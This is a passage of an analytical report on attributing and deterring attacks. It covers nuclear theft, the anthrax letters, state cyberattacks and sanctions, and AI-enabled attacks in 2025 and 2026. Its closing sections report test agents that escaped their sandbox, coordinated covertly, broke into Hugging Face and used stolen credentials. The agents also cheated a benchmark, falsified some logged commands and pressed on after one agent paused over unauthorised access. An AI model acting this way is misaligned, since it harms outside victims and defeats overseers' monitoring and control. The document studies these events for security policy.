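Terrorists might also steal the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed that no sane government would hand over a bomb, but thought theft a much more realistic danger. It put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms, some of it poorly guarded. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* also considered theft, mainly from Russia or Pakistan, likelier than a deliberate transfer. By 2008, authorities had seized more than 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 400 grams of plutonium over 15 years, probably a small part of what was on the black market. However, the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) judged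 the probability of nuclear terrorism low, partly because governments have improved security and building a bomb is hard.

Theft undermines the second step because thieves need no connection to the state that made the material. Uranium has the same isotopes whether a general gave it away or a guard stole it, so investigators may know where it came from without knowing who is selling it. Chichester lists seizures of smuggled uranium in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. He also cites a news report in which American officials said that an unknown black marketeer from Russia had fuel for a nuclear bomb.

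Press thought that no leader who feared retaliation would give terrorists a bomb and then claim that a rogue officer had stolen it, because he would be risking his country on the hope that his enemies would show mercy. This is a good argument about faked thefts, but it does not cover real ones. Press accepted that a rogue commander might acquire a bomb if a regime collapsed, and said that the article had examined only deliberate transfers.

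The same reader doubted that a government would destroy a country on circumstantial evidence. Press replied that the intelligence gathered after the attacks of 2001 had been compelling. But the 97 per cent figure measures only how often investigators named a terrorist group, and they may not always have had enough evidence to justify a war against its sponsor. Leah cites the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as signs that the United States would retaliate. Afghanistan's rulers had sheltered al-Qaeda, but Iraq had not carried out the attacks, so the invasion of Iraq is better evidence that the United States will use force than that it will choose the right target.

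Deterrence can survive some doubt about who was responsible, because the punishment would be so severe. Suppose that a victim has a 97 per cent chance of identifying the terrorists, a 90 per cent chance of then identifying their sponsor, and a 50 per cent chance of being willing and able to retaliate. The sponsor then faces about a 44 per cent chance of punishment. If punishment would mean a loss of 100 units, the sponsor should hold back unless it expects to gain more than 44 units from the attack. Only the 97 per cent figure comes from data, and those data cover attacks of a different kind.

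### Holding the supplier responsible

Terrorists may want credit for a nuclear attack, so the threat of being identified may not deter them. It is more likely to deter the people they depend on, such as a government with material to sell or an engineer who works for money.

The United States has therefore threatened suppliers as well as attackers. Bush's 2006 warning to North Korea became a general doctrine, under which the United States would hold any state "fully accountable" for helping terrorists acquire or use nuclear weapons. Also in 2006, President Jacques Chirac warned that leaders who used terrorist methods against France could face a conventional response or one "of a different kind". The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* notes that a 2018 American strategy tied such threats to forensics, on the grounds that deterring states from supporting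 nuclear terrorists required the means to attribute that support quickly and accurately.

The phrase "fully accountable" could mean almost anything. The Wilson Center wants a more explicit warning to North Korea that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to overthrow its government by non-nuclear means.

The doctrine is most contentious when a state loses material through negligence, and Pakistan is the usual example. In 2008 Allison asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. The threat of punishment would give them a reason to. Suppose the punishment would do the state 100 units of harm, and better security would cut the chance of a theft that led to an attack from 3 to 1 per cent. Better security would then reduce the state's expected harm from punishment by 2 units, in addition to its other benefits.

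But the same threat gives a state a reason to hide a theft. After an attack, the victim would urgently need to know how much material was missing and whether there was a second bomb. The American Physical Society and AAAS group thought it important to cooperate with most states whose material turned up in the wrong hands, to prevent further losses. A state that feared punishment might refuse to help, or to contribute to a library of samples that could later incriminate it.

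The threat may not be believable either, since carrying it out could mean attacking a nuclear power for failing to prevent a theft. If terrorists did believe it, they could start a war by stealing nuclear material from a country they wanted attacked. Baliga and colleagues identified a similar weakness in proposals to punish a government for every cyberattack from its territory.

A government could threaten to punish states for concealing a theft rather than for suffering one, and promise leniency to any state that reported its loss at once. That would remove much of the incentive to stay silent, but investigators would still have to work out whether the reported theft was genuine.

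### The anthrax letters

Investigators tried a similar method on a biological weapon after the anthrax letters of 2001. In September and October that year, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters praised Allah and called for death to America, which suggested that a foreign terrorist had sent them.

Scientists found that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which relatively few laboratories held. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual. The scientists developed tests for four of the mutations responsible, and eight of the FBI's samples tested positive for all four. Laboratory records linked all eight to a single flask, RMR-1029, at an army research institute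 in Maryland.

More than a hundred people had access to the flask or to material from it. If each was equally likely to be guilty, then under the suspect-pool formula investigators would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900 to be 95 per cent confident that a particular person was guilty.

Investigators had already cast suspicion on the wrong man. In August 2002 the US attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the institute, a "person of interest". In 2008 the government agreed to settle with Hatfill for $5.8 million, and the Justice Department acknowledged that he had not had access to the anthrax in the letters.

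The investigation later turned to Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. Besides genetics, its evidence included his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

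In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the anthrax did come from the flask, someone must have used a little of the contents to grow a new batch, so even a perfect match would not have shown who grew it or where.

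The FBI had unusual advantages in this case. The strain was rare, and most of the people with access to the flask worked at American institutions, where agents could question them and search their records. The investigation still took almost seven years. A victim that traced an attack to a foreign government's laboratory might never be able to complete such an investigation.

### From nuclear material to model files

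AI models are harder to keep track of than bomb material. An inventory may reveal a theft of uranium because less of it remains, but copying a model's files leaves the originals unchanged. Anthrax falls between the two, because a thief needs only a few spores to grow more, but the new bacteria may carry recognisable mutations. Copying a file introduces no such changes, so every copy is identical to the original.

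Unlike plutonium-241, a copied file contains nothing that decays at a known rate. The file may have a date attached, but an attacker can change it.

A nuclear bomb scatters its own material over the target, but an AI attack may not leave any part of the model behind, because the attacker can run it on a distant computer and the victim sees only what it does. If investigators do recover the model's files, perhaps from a hijacked server, they can compare them with the developer's originals and identify an unaltered model with near certainty. Nuclear laboratories can rarely be so sure about a sample. But the match would not reveal who ran the model. A developer could help investigators trace a copy by giving each authorised holder a slightly different one, although a thief might remove the differences by retraining the model.

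Intercepted messages, informants and tips from allies should be as useful against an AI-enabled attack as against a bombing, because they concern the people involved rather than the weapon. Tracing terrorists to a state sponsor is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because terrorists might obtain a powerful AI model without any state's help. The dispute over negligence also applies to AI, because a developer that expects punishment if its model is stolen has a reason to guard it better, but also a reason to keep quiet about a theft.

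## Cyberattacks: who was named, and what followed

Anonymous cyberattacks, unlike nuclear attacks, are common, and governments often name those responsible. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 official public attributions by just four countries, 109 of them by the United States. The record of such attacks shows how often the need for a rare skill has pointed to the right culprit, and what happened to culprits after a government named them.

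### Stuxnet

A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after its makers first released it. The malware exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. It did no damage on most computers because it targeted Siemens industrial controllers attached to motors that ran at the speeds of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It changed the motors' speeds while showing the operators normal readings.

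By September 2010 the German engineer Ralph Langner had concluded that Stuxnet was built to sabotage a single target, and suggested that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Commentators suspected Israel and the United States almost at once. In June 2012, based on interviews with officials, the *New York Times* reported that the two countries had developed Stuxnet together. Neither government has officially admitted a role.

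So few actors had the necessary skill that private groups and most governments could be ruled out, as Rid and Buchanan argued. Russia and China also had capable engineers, but they had much less reason to wreck Iranian centrifuges in secret, so the attribution depended heavily on motive. The most detailed confirmation came from officials who talked to a reporter.

Iran may have retaliated without waiting for that confirmation. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers at two companies linked to its Revolutionary Guard flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against state-linked hackers, reports that analysts saw the attacks as a response to Stuxnet and to sanctions.

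### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, hackers broke into at least 11 American military systems while the United States was sending 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible war with Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise and found that the hackers had used Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), this route and the timing led officials to ask whether Iraq was responsible.

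The hackers had used a flaw in a common operating system that specialists had known about for roughly a year, so many people could have done the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 5,000 capable actors and that the timing made Iraq 100 times as likely a culprit as any other. Suppose also that traffic through Emirnet was 50 times as probable if Iraq was guilty as if it was not. The chance that Iraq was guilty would still have been only 50 per cent.

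The Air Force alerted the FBI on 3 February. The hackers had passed through computers at Harvard University, which handed over its records. A court allowed investigators to intercept the hackers' data. On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Both confessed in front of their parents and gave information about an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. The FBI's *Items Proposed for Dissemination* (1998) and the papers filed with it show that the investigation had led to an arrest in Israel by 18 March.

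Investigators took about three weeks to find the Californians among thousands of possible suspects. They were lucky that the hackers kept going, because a wiretap can record only activity that is still happening. It would not have helped them find an attacker who blacked out a city once and then stopped.

### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attack affected internet access, the broadcast systems and the Games' website, and many people could not print their tickets.

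North Korea was an obvious suspect, and evidence in the malware seemed to confirm its involvement. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, by researchers at the security firm Kaspersky, describes the main clue. Programs built with Microsoft's programming software contain a Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build them. The part of the malware that erased files had a Rich header identical to one in malware from North Korea's Lazarus Group.

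But the header listed tools from a 1990s version of the software, while the code could only have come from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware. The researchers also found a second copy of the malware, apparently prepared in a hurry soon after the attack, in which the attackers had forgotten to fake the header. The researchers had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February, but thought it "too good to be true" and did not publicly blame anyone.

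Discovering the forgery discredited a clue against North Korea but did not reveal who had planted it. *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, an analysis by Rascagneres and Lee for the technology company Cisco, concluded that the evidence was too contradictory to identify the attacker without help from intelligence agencies. About two weeks after the attack, anonymous American intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They said it had also used North Korean internet addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). In South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'*, analysts suggested that Russia attacked because Olympic officials had punished it for doping.

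Private researchers later found public evidence for the same conclusion. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2019 that Michael Matonis, of the security firm FireEye, started with infected documents sent to Olympic targets. He traced the servers behind them to an internet domain that hackers had also used against American election systems in 2016. Hiding a connection like this is much harder than faking a file header, because the attacker must keep every operation separate for years.

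The United States made its formal accusation in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, by charging six GRU officers. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* credits help from South Korea, Britain's intelligence services, Google and Cisco, among others. If South Korea had needed to retaliate within days and had relied on clues in the malware, it might have blamed the wrong country.

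### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, is the closest thing to a natural experiment in diffusion, because it seemed to belong to one agency and then became available to everyone on a single day. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

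Before the leak, an attack using EternalBlue would have been strong evidence that the NSA was responsible. Afterwards, any competent hacker was about as likely to use it as the NSA, so its likelihood ratio fell to around 1. North Korean hackers used it four weeks after the leak in WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. In June, GRU hackers used it in NotPetya, which spread around the world from Ukraine and cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion.

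Investigators identified both groups from other evidence. Within three days of WannaCry, a Google researcher noticed that an early version of the malware shared code with older Lazarus malware. The FBI later traced email accounts and servers that linked WannaCry to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The hackers behind NotPetya hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like extortion, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The security firm ESET linked NotPetya within days to a group that had spent years attacking Ukrainian targets.

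The American government took longer to assign blame publicly, naming North Korea seven months after WannaCry and Russia nearly eight months after NotPetya.

These cases are good evidence that investigators can still find the culprit when a leak makes one clue useless. But investigators recognized both groups from their long histories of attacks. A first-time attacker could have downloaded EternalBlue and left investigators much less to compare.

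The assumption that only the NSA held its tools was also wrong before the leak. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of other NSA tools since at least March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group may have copied them from an attack it had observed. A victim who recognised those tools in 2016 would have had good reason to blame the United States for an attack by the Chinese group.

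### Exploits from spyware companies

Companies that sell spyware to governments are a closer parallel to restricted access, because they claim to vet their customers. In August 2024, Google's Threat Analysis Group described attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites over the previous nine months. The attackers used exploits identical or very similar to ones Google had earlier seen from two such companies, Intellexa and NSO Group. Fixes for the flaws already existed, so the attacks worked only on phones that had not been updated.

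Google attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One clue was a program for stealing login cookies, which matched one used in an earlier operation that Google believed was also APT29's. Google could not have identified the group from the exploits alone, and it did not know whether the attackers had bought them, stolen them or worked them out from someone else's attack.

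An investigator who relied on the companies' customer lists would have started with the wrong governments, and a developer's list of vetted AI users could mislead in the same way.

### Charges and arrests

The United States first charged foreign government hackers in May 2014, when it charged five officers of the Chinese army. Hinck and Maurer collected 24 cases up to 2019 in which a foreign state was, or probably was, behind the hacking or online influence operation. The cases covered 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria. American authorities or their allies had arrested 6 per cent of these people.

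American prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or judge that there is probable cause, and be ready to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators had therefore largely solved the problem of identifying these 93 people. If uncertainty about who was responsible were the main obstacle to punishment, most of them should have ended up in court.

Under the deterrence condition, a 6 per cent chance of a punishment worth 100 deters only a hacker who expects to gain less than 6. Most hackers face a smaller chance, because prosecutors never charge them.

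Most of the people arrested had worked for a state without being part of its government. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman arrested in Canada, had told military hackers which files to steal from American aircraft makers. Karim Baratov, a criminal also arrested in Canada, received a five-year sentence for helping Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts. German police arrested a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Assad government, and the FBI arrested a Chinese malware specialist in Los Angeles.

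| Attack | Government names a state | US charges | Reported arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2014 | March 2017 | March 2017 | One hired hacker |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | December 2014 | September 2018 | None |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | December 2017 | September 2018 | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | February 2018 | October 2020 | None |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | October 2020 | October 2020 | None |

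Whether a suspect is caught depends more on where he travels than on whether he works for a government. Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian criminal, ran a huge network of hijacked computers, which he also searched for material of interest to Russian intelligence. The United States charged him in 2014 but could not arrest him because he stayed in Russia. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's security ministry, travelled to Belgium, which extradited him to the United States in 2018 on charges of stealing trade secrets. His case did not involve hacking.

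Even suspects who are caught may not stand trial. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught several GRU officers who had come to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. They had diplomatic passports and the United States had no charges ready, so the Dutch expelled them. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian arrested in Turkey, pleaded guilty in an American court to hacking an engineering company. President Obama then pardoned him as part of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

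Charges also punish the operator, although the sponsor usually makes the decision to attack. A charged GRU officer can no longer travel safely to countries that might arrest him, but his superiors can give the next operation to someone else. If anything, the travel limits give him fewer reasons to leave the service.

### Governments that hold back

Some attacks never lead to charges, even when officials are fairly sure who was responsible. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, probably Chinese intelligence officers, had taken the records of 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. The US government treated the theft as ordinary espionage, which it also carries out, and Hinck and Maurer found no charges for it.

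Other considerations can also outweigh a government's wish to punish. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers linked to China's security ministry over a 12-year campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The Justice Department reportedly also wanted sanctions on several Chinese companies, but the Treasury objected that this would go too far during a trade war.

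Charges can expose intelligence sources and provoke retaliation. Russia sanctioned American justice officials after the United States took custody of a Russian hacker in the Maldives. Hinck and Maurer found no case of an adversary charging American officials in return, although former NSA hackers worried about it.

### Sanctions

Governments can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. The United States imposed them on North Korea in January 2015, less than two months after the Sony attack. North Korean hackers went on to rob Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and release WannaCry in 2017. In 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The sanctions did not stop the hacking, though nobody can say how much there would have been without them.

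RUSI, a British defence think tank, gathered current and former officials and other specialists in September 2025 to discuss what cyber sanctions had achieved. They thought the effect depended on the target. Sanctions had made it much harder for North Korean hackers to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money, and had cut some Iranians off from Western technology and banks. Russian intelligence officers had sometimes won praise at home for appearing on a sanctions list. Criminal groups were more vulnerable, because sanctions drove away their partners and forced the groups to keep changing their names.

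This is the judgement of people who helped design or study the sanctions, and they give few figures to support it. The European Union had listed only 17 people and four organisations under its cyber sanctions, and RUSI found little data on whether anyone had frozen their assets. Every listing needs the agreement of all 27 member states, some of which are reluctant to share the intelligence behind an accusation.

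European governments have since become bolder. In July 2025, Britain imposed sanctions on 18 GRU officers and three of the agency's units, according to Chatham House. A year later, Britain and the EU announced their first joint package. The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that Britain listed 24 people and organisations, including three senior GRU figures and a company accused of helping to recruit hackers from Russian universities. According to teiss' *UK and EU cyber sanctions raise pressure on Russian threat actors*, the package followed an attack on Poland's energy infrastructure that Britain and its allies attributed to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Earlier sanctions had evidently not deterred Russia's agencies from attacking European power systems.

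### Whether attacks declined

The best evidence of restraint by a state comes from China. In May 2014 the United States charged the five army officers, and a month later Canada arrested Su Bin. In 2015 American officials prepared sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal secrets for its companies.

FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges may have contributed, but FireEye also pointed to President Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, so quieter hacking would also have looked like a decline.

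By late 2017, American researchers were reporting that theft of trade secrets was rising again, and some thought China had moved the hacking from its army to its security ministry. If so, part of the earlier decline may have been a pause during the handover. In December 2018, the United States accused China of breaking the agreement.

The Chinese case suggests that governments respond more to broad economic threats than to action against individual hackers, because a government can ignore charges against five of its officers more easily than the loss of an export market. RUSI's participants thought that sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect, but that the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations.

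Later charges had no such visible effect. Nearly five years after the first case, WABE's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?* reported that attacks had not declined as indictments increased. CFR's *Indicting Russia’s Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* predicted that the 2020 charges would not change Russia's behaviour. In April 2022, ESET and the Ukrainian authorities reported that hackers from the same unit had tried to cut the power in part of Ukraine. By then Russia was fighting a full-scale war there, and the threat of an American trial is unlikely to have mattered much.

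None of this is a controlled comparison. Governments tend to bring charges when hacking is getting worse, so a rise afterwards doesn't prove that the charges failed. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, concluded that it is unclear whether deterrence has reduced the number or severity of attacks on essential services. They also note that it is hard to show that any particular measure caused a change.

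### Measurements from a criminal market

Researchers have better data on criminals who sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers pay a few dollars a month, and many are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when police in several countries acted against these services.

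In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to the largest services, and American and British police arrested seven people. The FBI seized another 13 domains in May 2023. British police also set up fake services that warned anyone who tried to register. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized domains and compared them with three collections of attack records, which together held about 47 million entries.

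The first seizures cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but for no more than about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. Some operators gave up. The second round had little effect on the number of attacks.

An earlier British campaign did better in one respect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people in Britain that buying such attacks was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. That contrast is stronger evidence that the advertisements worked than a change in Britain alone would be. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

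These customers are probably much easier to deter than an intelligence agency. Many didn't know they were breaking the law, had little to gain, and lived where police could visit them. Even so, deterrence faded whenever the police stopped reminding them.

### The seizure of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 the United States seized web domains used by two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) said a state-sponsored group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing, had created and run the platforms. QTFY's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department. The FBI's director said Chinese hackers had used the platforms to hide where their attacks came from.

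The investigators had identified the tools, the group and its employer, even though the platforms were meant to prevent this. But QTFY had been working for the Chinese government since at least 2018, according to Lawfare, and the security firm Lumen had been tracking its network for a year. The United States took more than four years to disrupt an earlier Chinese network, Raptor Train, which began in May 2020. Hackers have used their equipment for years by the time such a seizure comes.

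The effect on QTFY could be even briefer than on the criminal services. Those services lost most of their visitors because customers couldn't find the new addresses, whereas a contractor can tell its government client the new address. But rebuilding a worldwide network of hijacked devices takes more work than registering a new domain. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* quotes Lauryn Williams, a former White House cyber official, who thought the court documents showed China "doubling down" on its strategy.

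Hinck and Maurer argued in 2020 that charges were most useful for disrupting hackers, as part of what they called persistent enforcement. Disruption makes each operation slower and more expensive, and it works even if the hackers don't fear punishment. Investigators still have to find the hackers' equipment, but they don't need to prove who gave the orders.

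## AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and 2026: who could be identified

The victim of an AI-enabled attack has its own logs, and the company that runs the model may have others. In most cases made public in 2025 and 2026, investigators had only one of these sources and only partly identified the attacker.

### A campaign that the provider saw

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude model that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, whose targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. Its report that November attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

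Anthropic could be sure which model the attackers used, since they were using its own service. Its case against the operator and sponsor is harder to judge, because the report named no individuals and did not explain how Anthropic had connected the group to the Chinese government. Security researchers also complained that the report listed none of the internet addresses or malicious files that other companies could have looked for on their own networks.

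Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these details, since publishing them would show attackers which mistakes to avoid. But a company that sells AI models also benefits from a reputation for catching hackers, and outsiders could not check its conclusion. A government trying to persuade its allies to sanction China would have needed more evidence than Anthropic published.

Anthropic has since made weaker claims about some other groups. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. A group can share a government's aims without taking its orders or money, so "aligned" does not establish who sponsored the campaign.

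### Attacks without a provider's help

The security firm Dream, which investigated the July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, could not tell which model the AI agents had used, so it could not know whether there was a provider to ask for records.

Investigators can sometimes identify attackers without knowing which AI model they used. In its August 2026 findings, TeamT5 identified the groups linked to the Chinese state even though it often could not say which open-weight model a group had used in a particular attack.

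Investigators can also find an attacker's own files. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, the firm recovered material showing that one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Despite the scale of the campaign, nobody has tied that person to a state.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, had much more evidence than most victims. While removing an intruder in July 2026, its staff retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. The company used these logs and its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026).

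Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it had informed the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) names no attacker. Staff had worked out that AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish, but did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without safeguards.

AI companies' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, but they blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Governments that restrict access to powerful models would therefore need a way to approve investigators before an attack.

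### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of how the companies discovered who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had been running the test on its models with some safeguards switched off. They also found that agents in the test had been storing files in somebody else's account at an outside company. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

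The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The 14 Hugging Face credentials were the weakest of these clues because the agents had found them in a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them too. An unrelated attacker was much less likely to have used the same storage account and left the name of an OpenAI server. Someone trying to frame OpenAI might have planted the server's name, but OpenAI's own logs recorded its agents carrying out the attack.

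Accounts differ on who discovered the problem. In a November lawsuit, California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, suggests that both accounts could be right if OpenAI learned from its own alert that agents had broken into its research network, and from Hugging Face that they had attacked another company.

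OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided not to stop it. A developer's logs help to identify an attacker only if somebody reads them, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

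### Whether a short list of suspects helped

Few organisations had models capable of such an attack, but this did not lead Hugging Face to OpenAI. The matching records would have been almost as convincing if thousands of organisations had been capable of it.

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Only OpenAI had the model, so a victim that recognised it would have had just one suspect. But OpenAI had not announced it, so outsiders could not have narrowed their search by asking who had access. The attack also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale the same month, so a victim would have had to suspect any customer who could get round its safeguards.

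The intruder's motive might have been more useful. It opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder had looked through cybersecurity data rather than anything a criminal could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Anyone looking for the answers to a test of AI models is probably testing a model. If that had narrowed the suspects to ten equally likely organisations, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171 would have been enough to identify one with 95 per cent confidence, and the name of an OpenAI server might have been that strong.

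A victim with only a few suspects can question them all, but in this case the answers could have been misleading. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI would probably have denied it in good faith. A search of customers' accounts would not have found the attacker either, because no customer was running the agents.

The case also provides little evidence about identifying deliberate attackers. OpenAI discovered that Hugging Face was the victim by asking it to cancel stolen credentials. A hostile group with a stolen copy of the model would not have made that request. Hugging Face would then have had records of the same 17,600 actions, but no second set of records to compare them with.

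### Relying on the developer's evidence

OpenAI could study a written record of the attackers' reasoning as they worked, which investigators of human hackers never see. It invited outside researchers to examine it, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

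Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Only OpenAI's records could have established the agents' motive, because Hugging Face's logs recorded only their actions.

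Those records also had weaknesses. Some agents learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors ultimately see. If later models become better at this, investigators will need logs that the agents cannot alter.

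OpenAI also chose which events the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A developer with more to hide could use the same powers to mislead the public. The central finding is convincing here because OpenAI admitted something that damaged its reputation. The same reasoning does not apply to GTG-1002, because Anthropic was blaming China rather than admitting a fault of its own.

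### Similar accidents at other developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had entered three companies' systems (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). Meta and Google later disclosed similar accidents. Until a developer checks its tests, the affected companies may not know whose model broke in, or even that there was a break-in.

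After these accidents, every victim of an AI-run attack has to consider whether it was unintended. A government might mistake a failed test for espionage. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to, or attacked, foreign government databases of sensitive health information. Schneier wrote that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis.

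Under the legal standards that Chen and colleagues describe, a private company's accident would generally not count as an act of its government. The affected government might still retaliate before learning that the attack was an accident, and retaliation would not deter future accidents.

### Deterrence when nobody ordered the attack

OpenAI built the models and ran the test, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took actions "that no human directed". There was no sponsor, and the closest thing to an operator was an AI agent that assigned tasks to many others. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

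Fear of being caught did not restrain the agents, and may have made the attack worse. Most had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. They expected the test to check their transcripts and reject those answers, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to look for a way to deceive the test. OpenAI had not set up such a check. This was a single episode, and the agents expected no penalty beyond failing the test, but it shows that the threat of detection can lead to more effort to hide misconduct instead of restraint.

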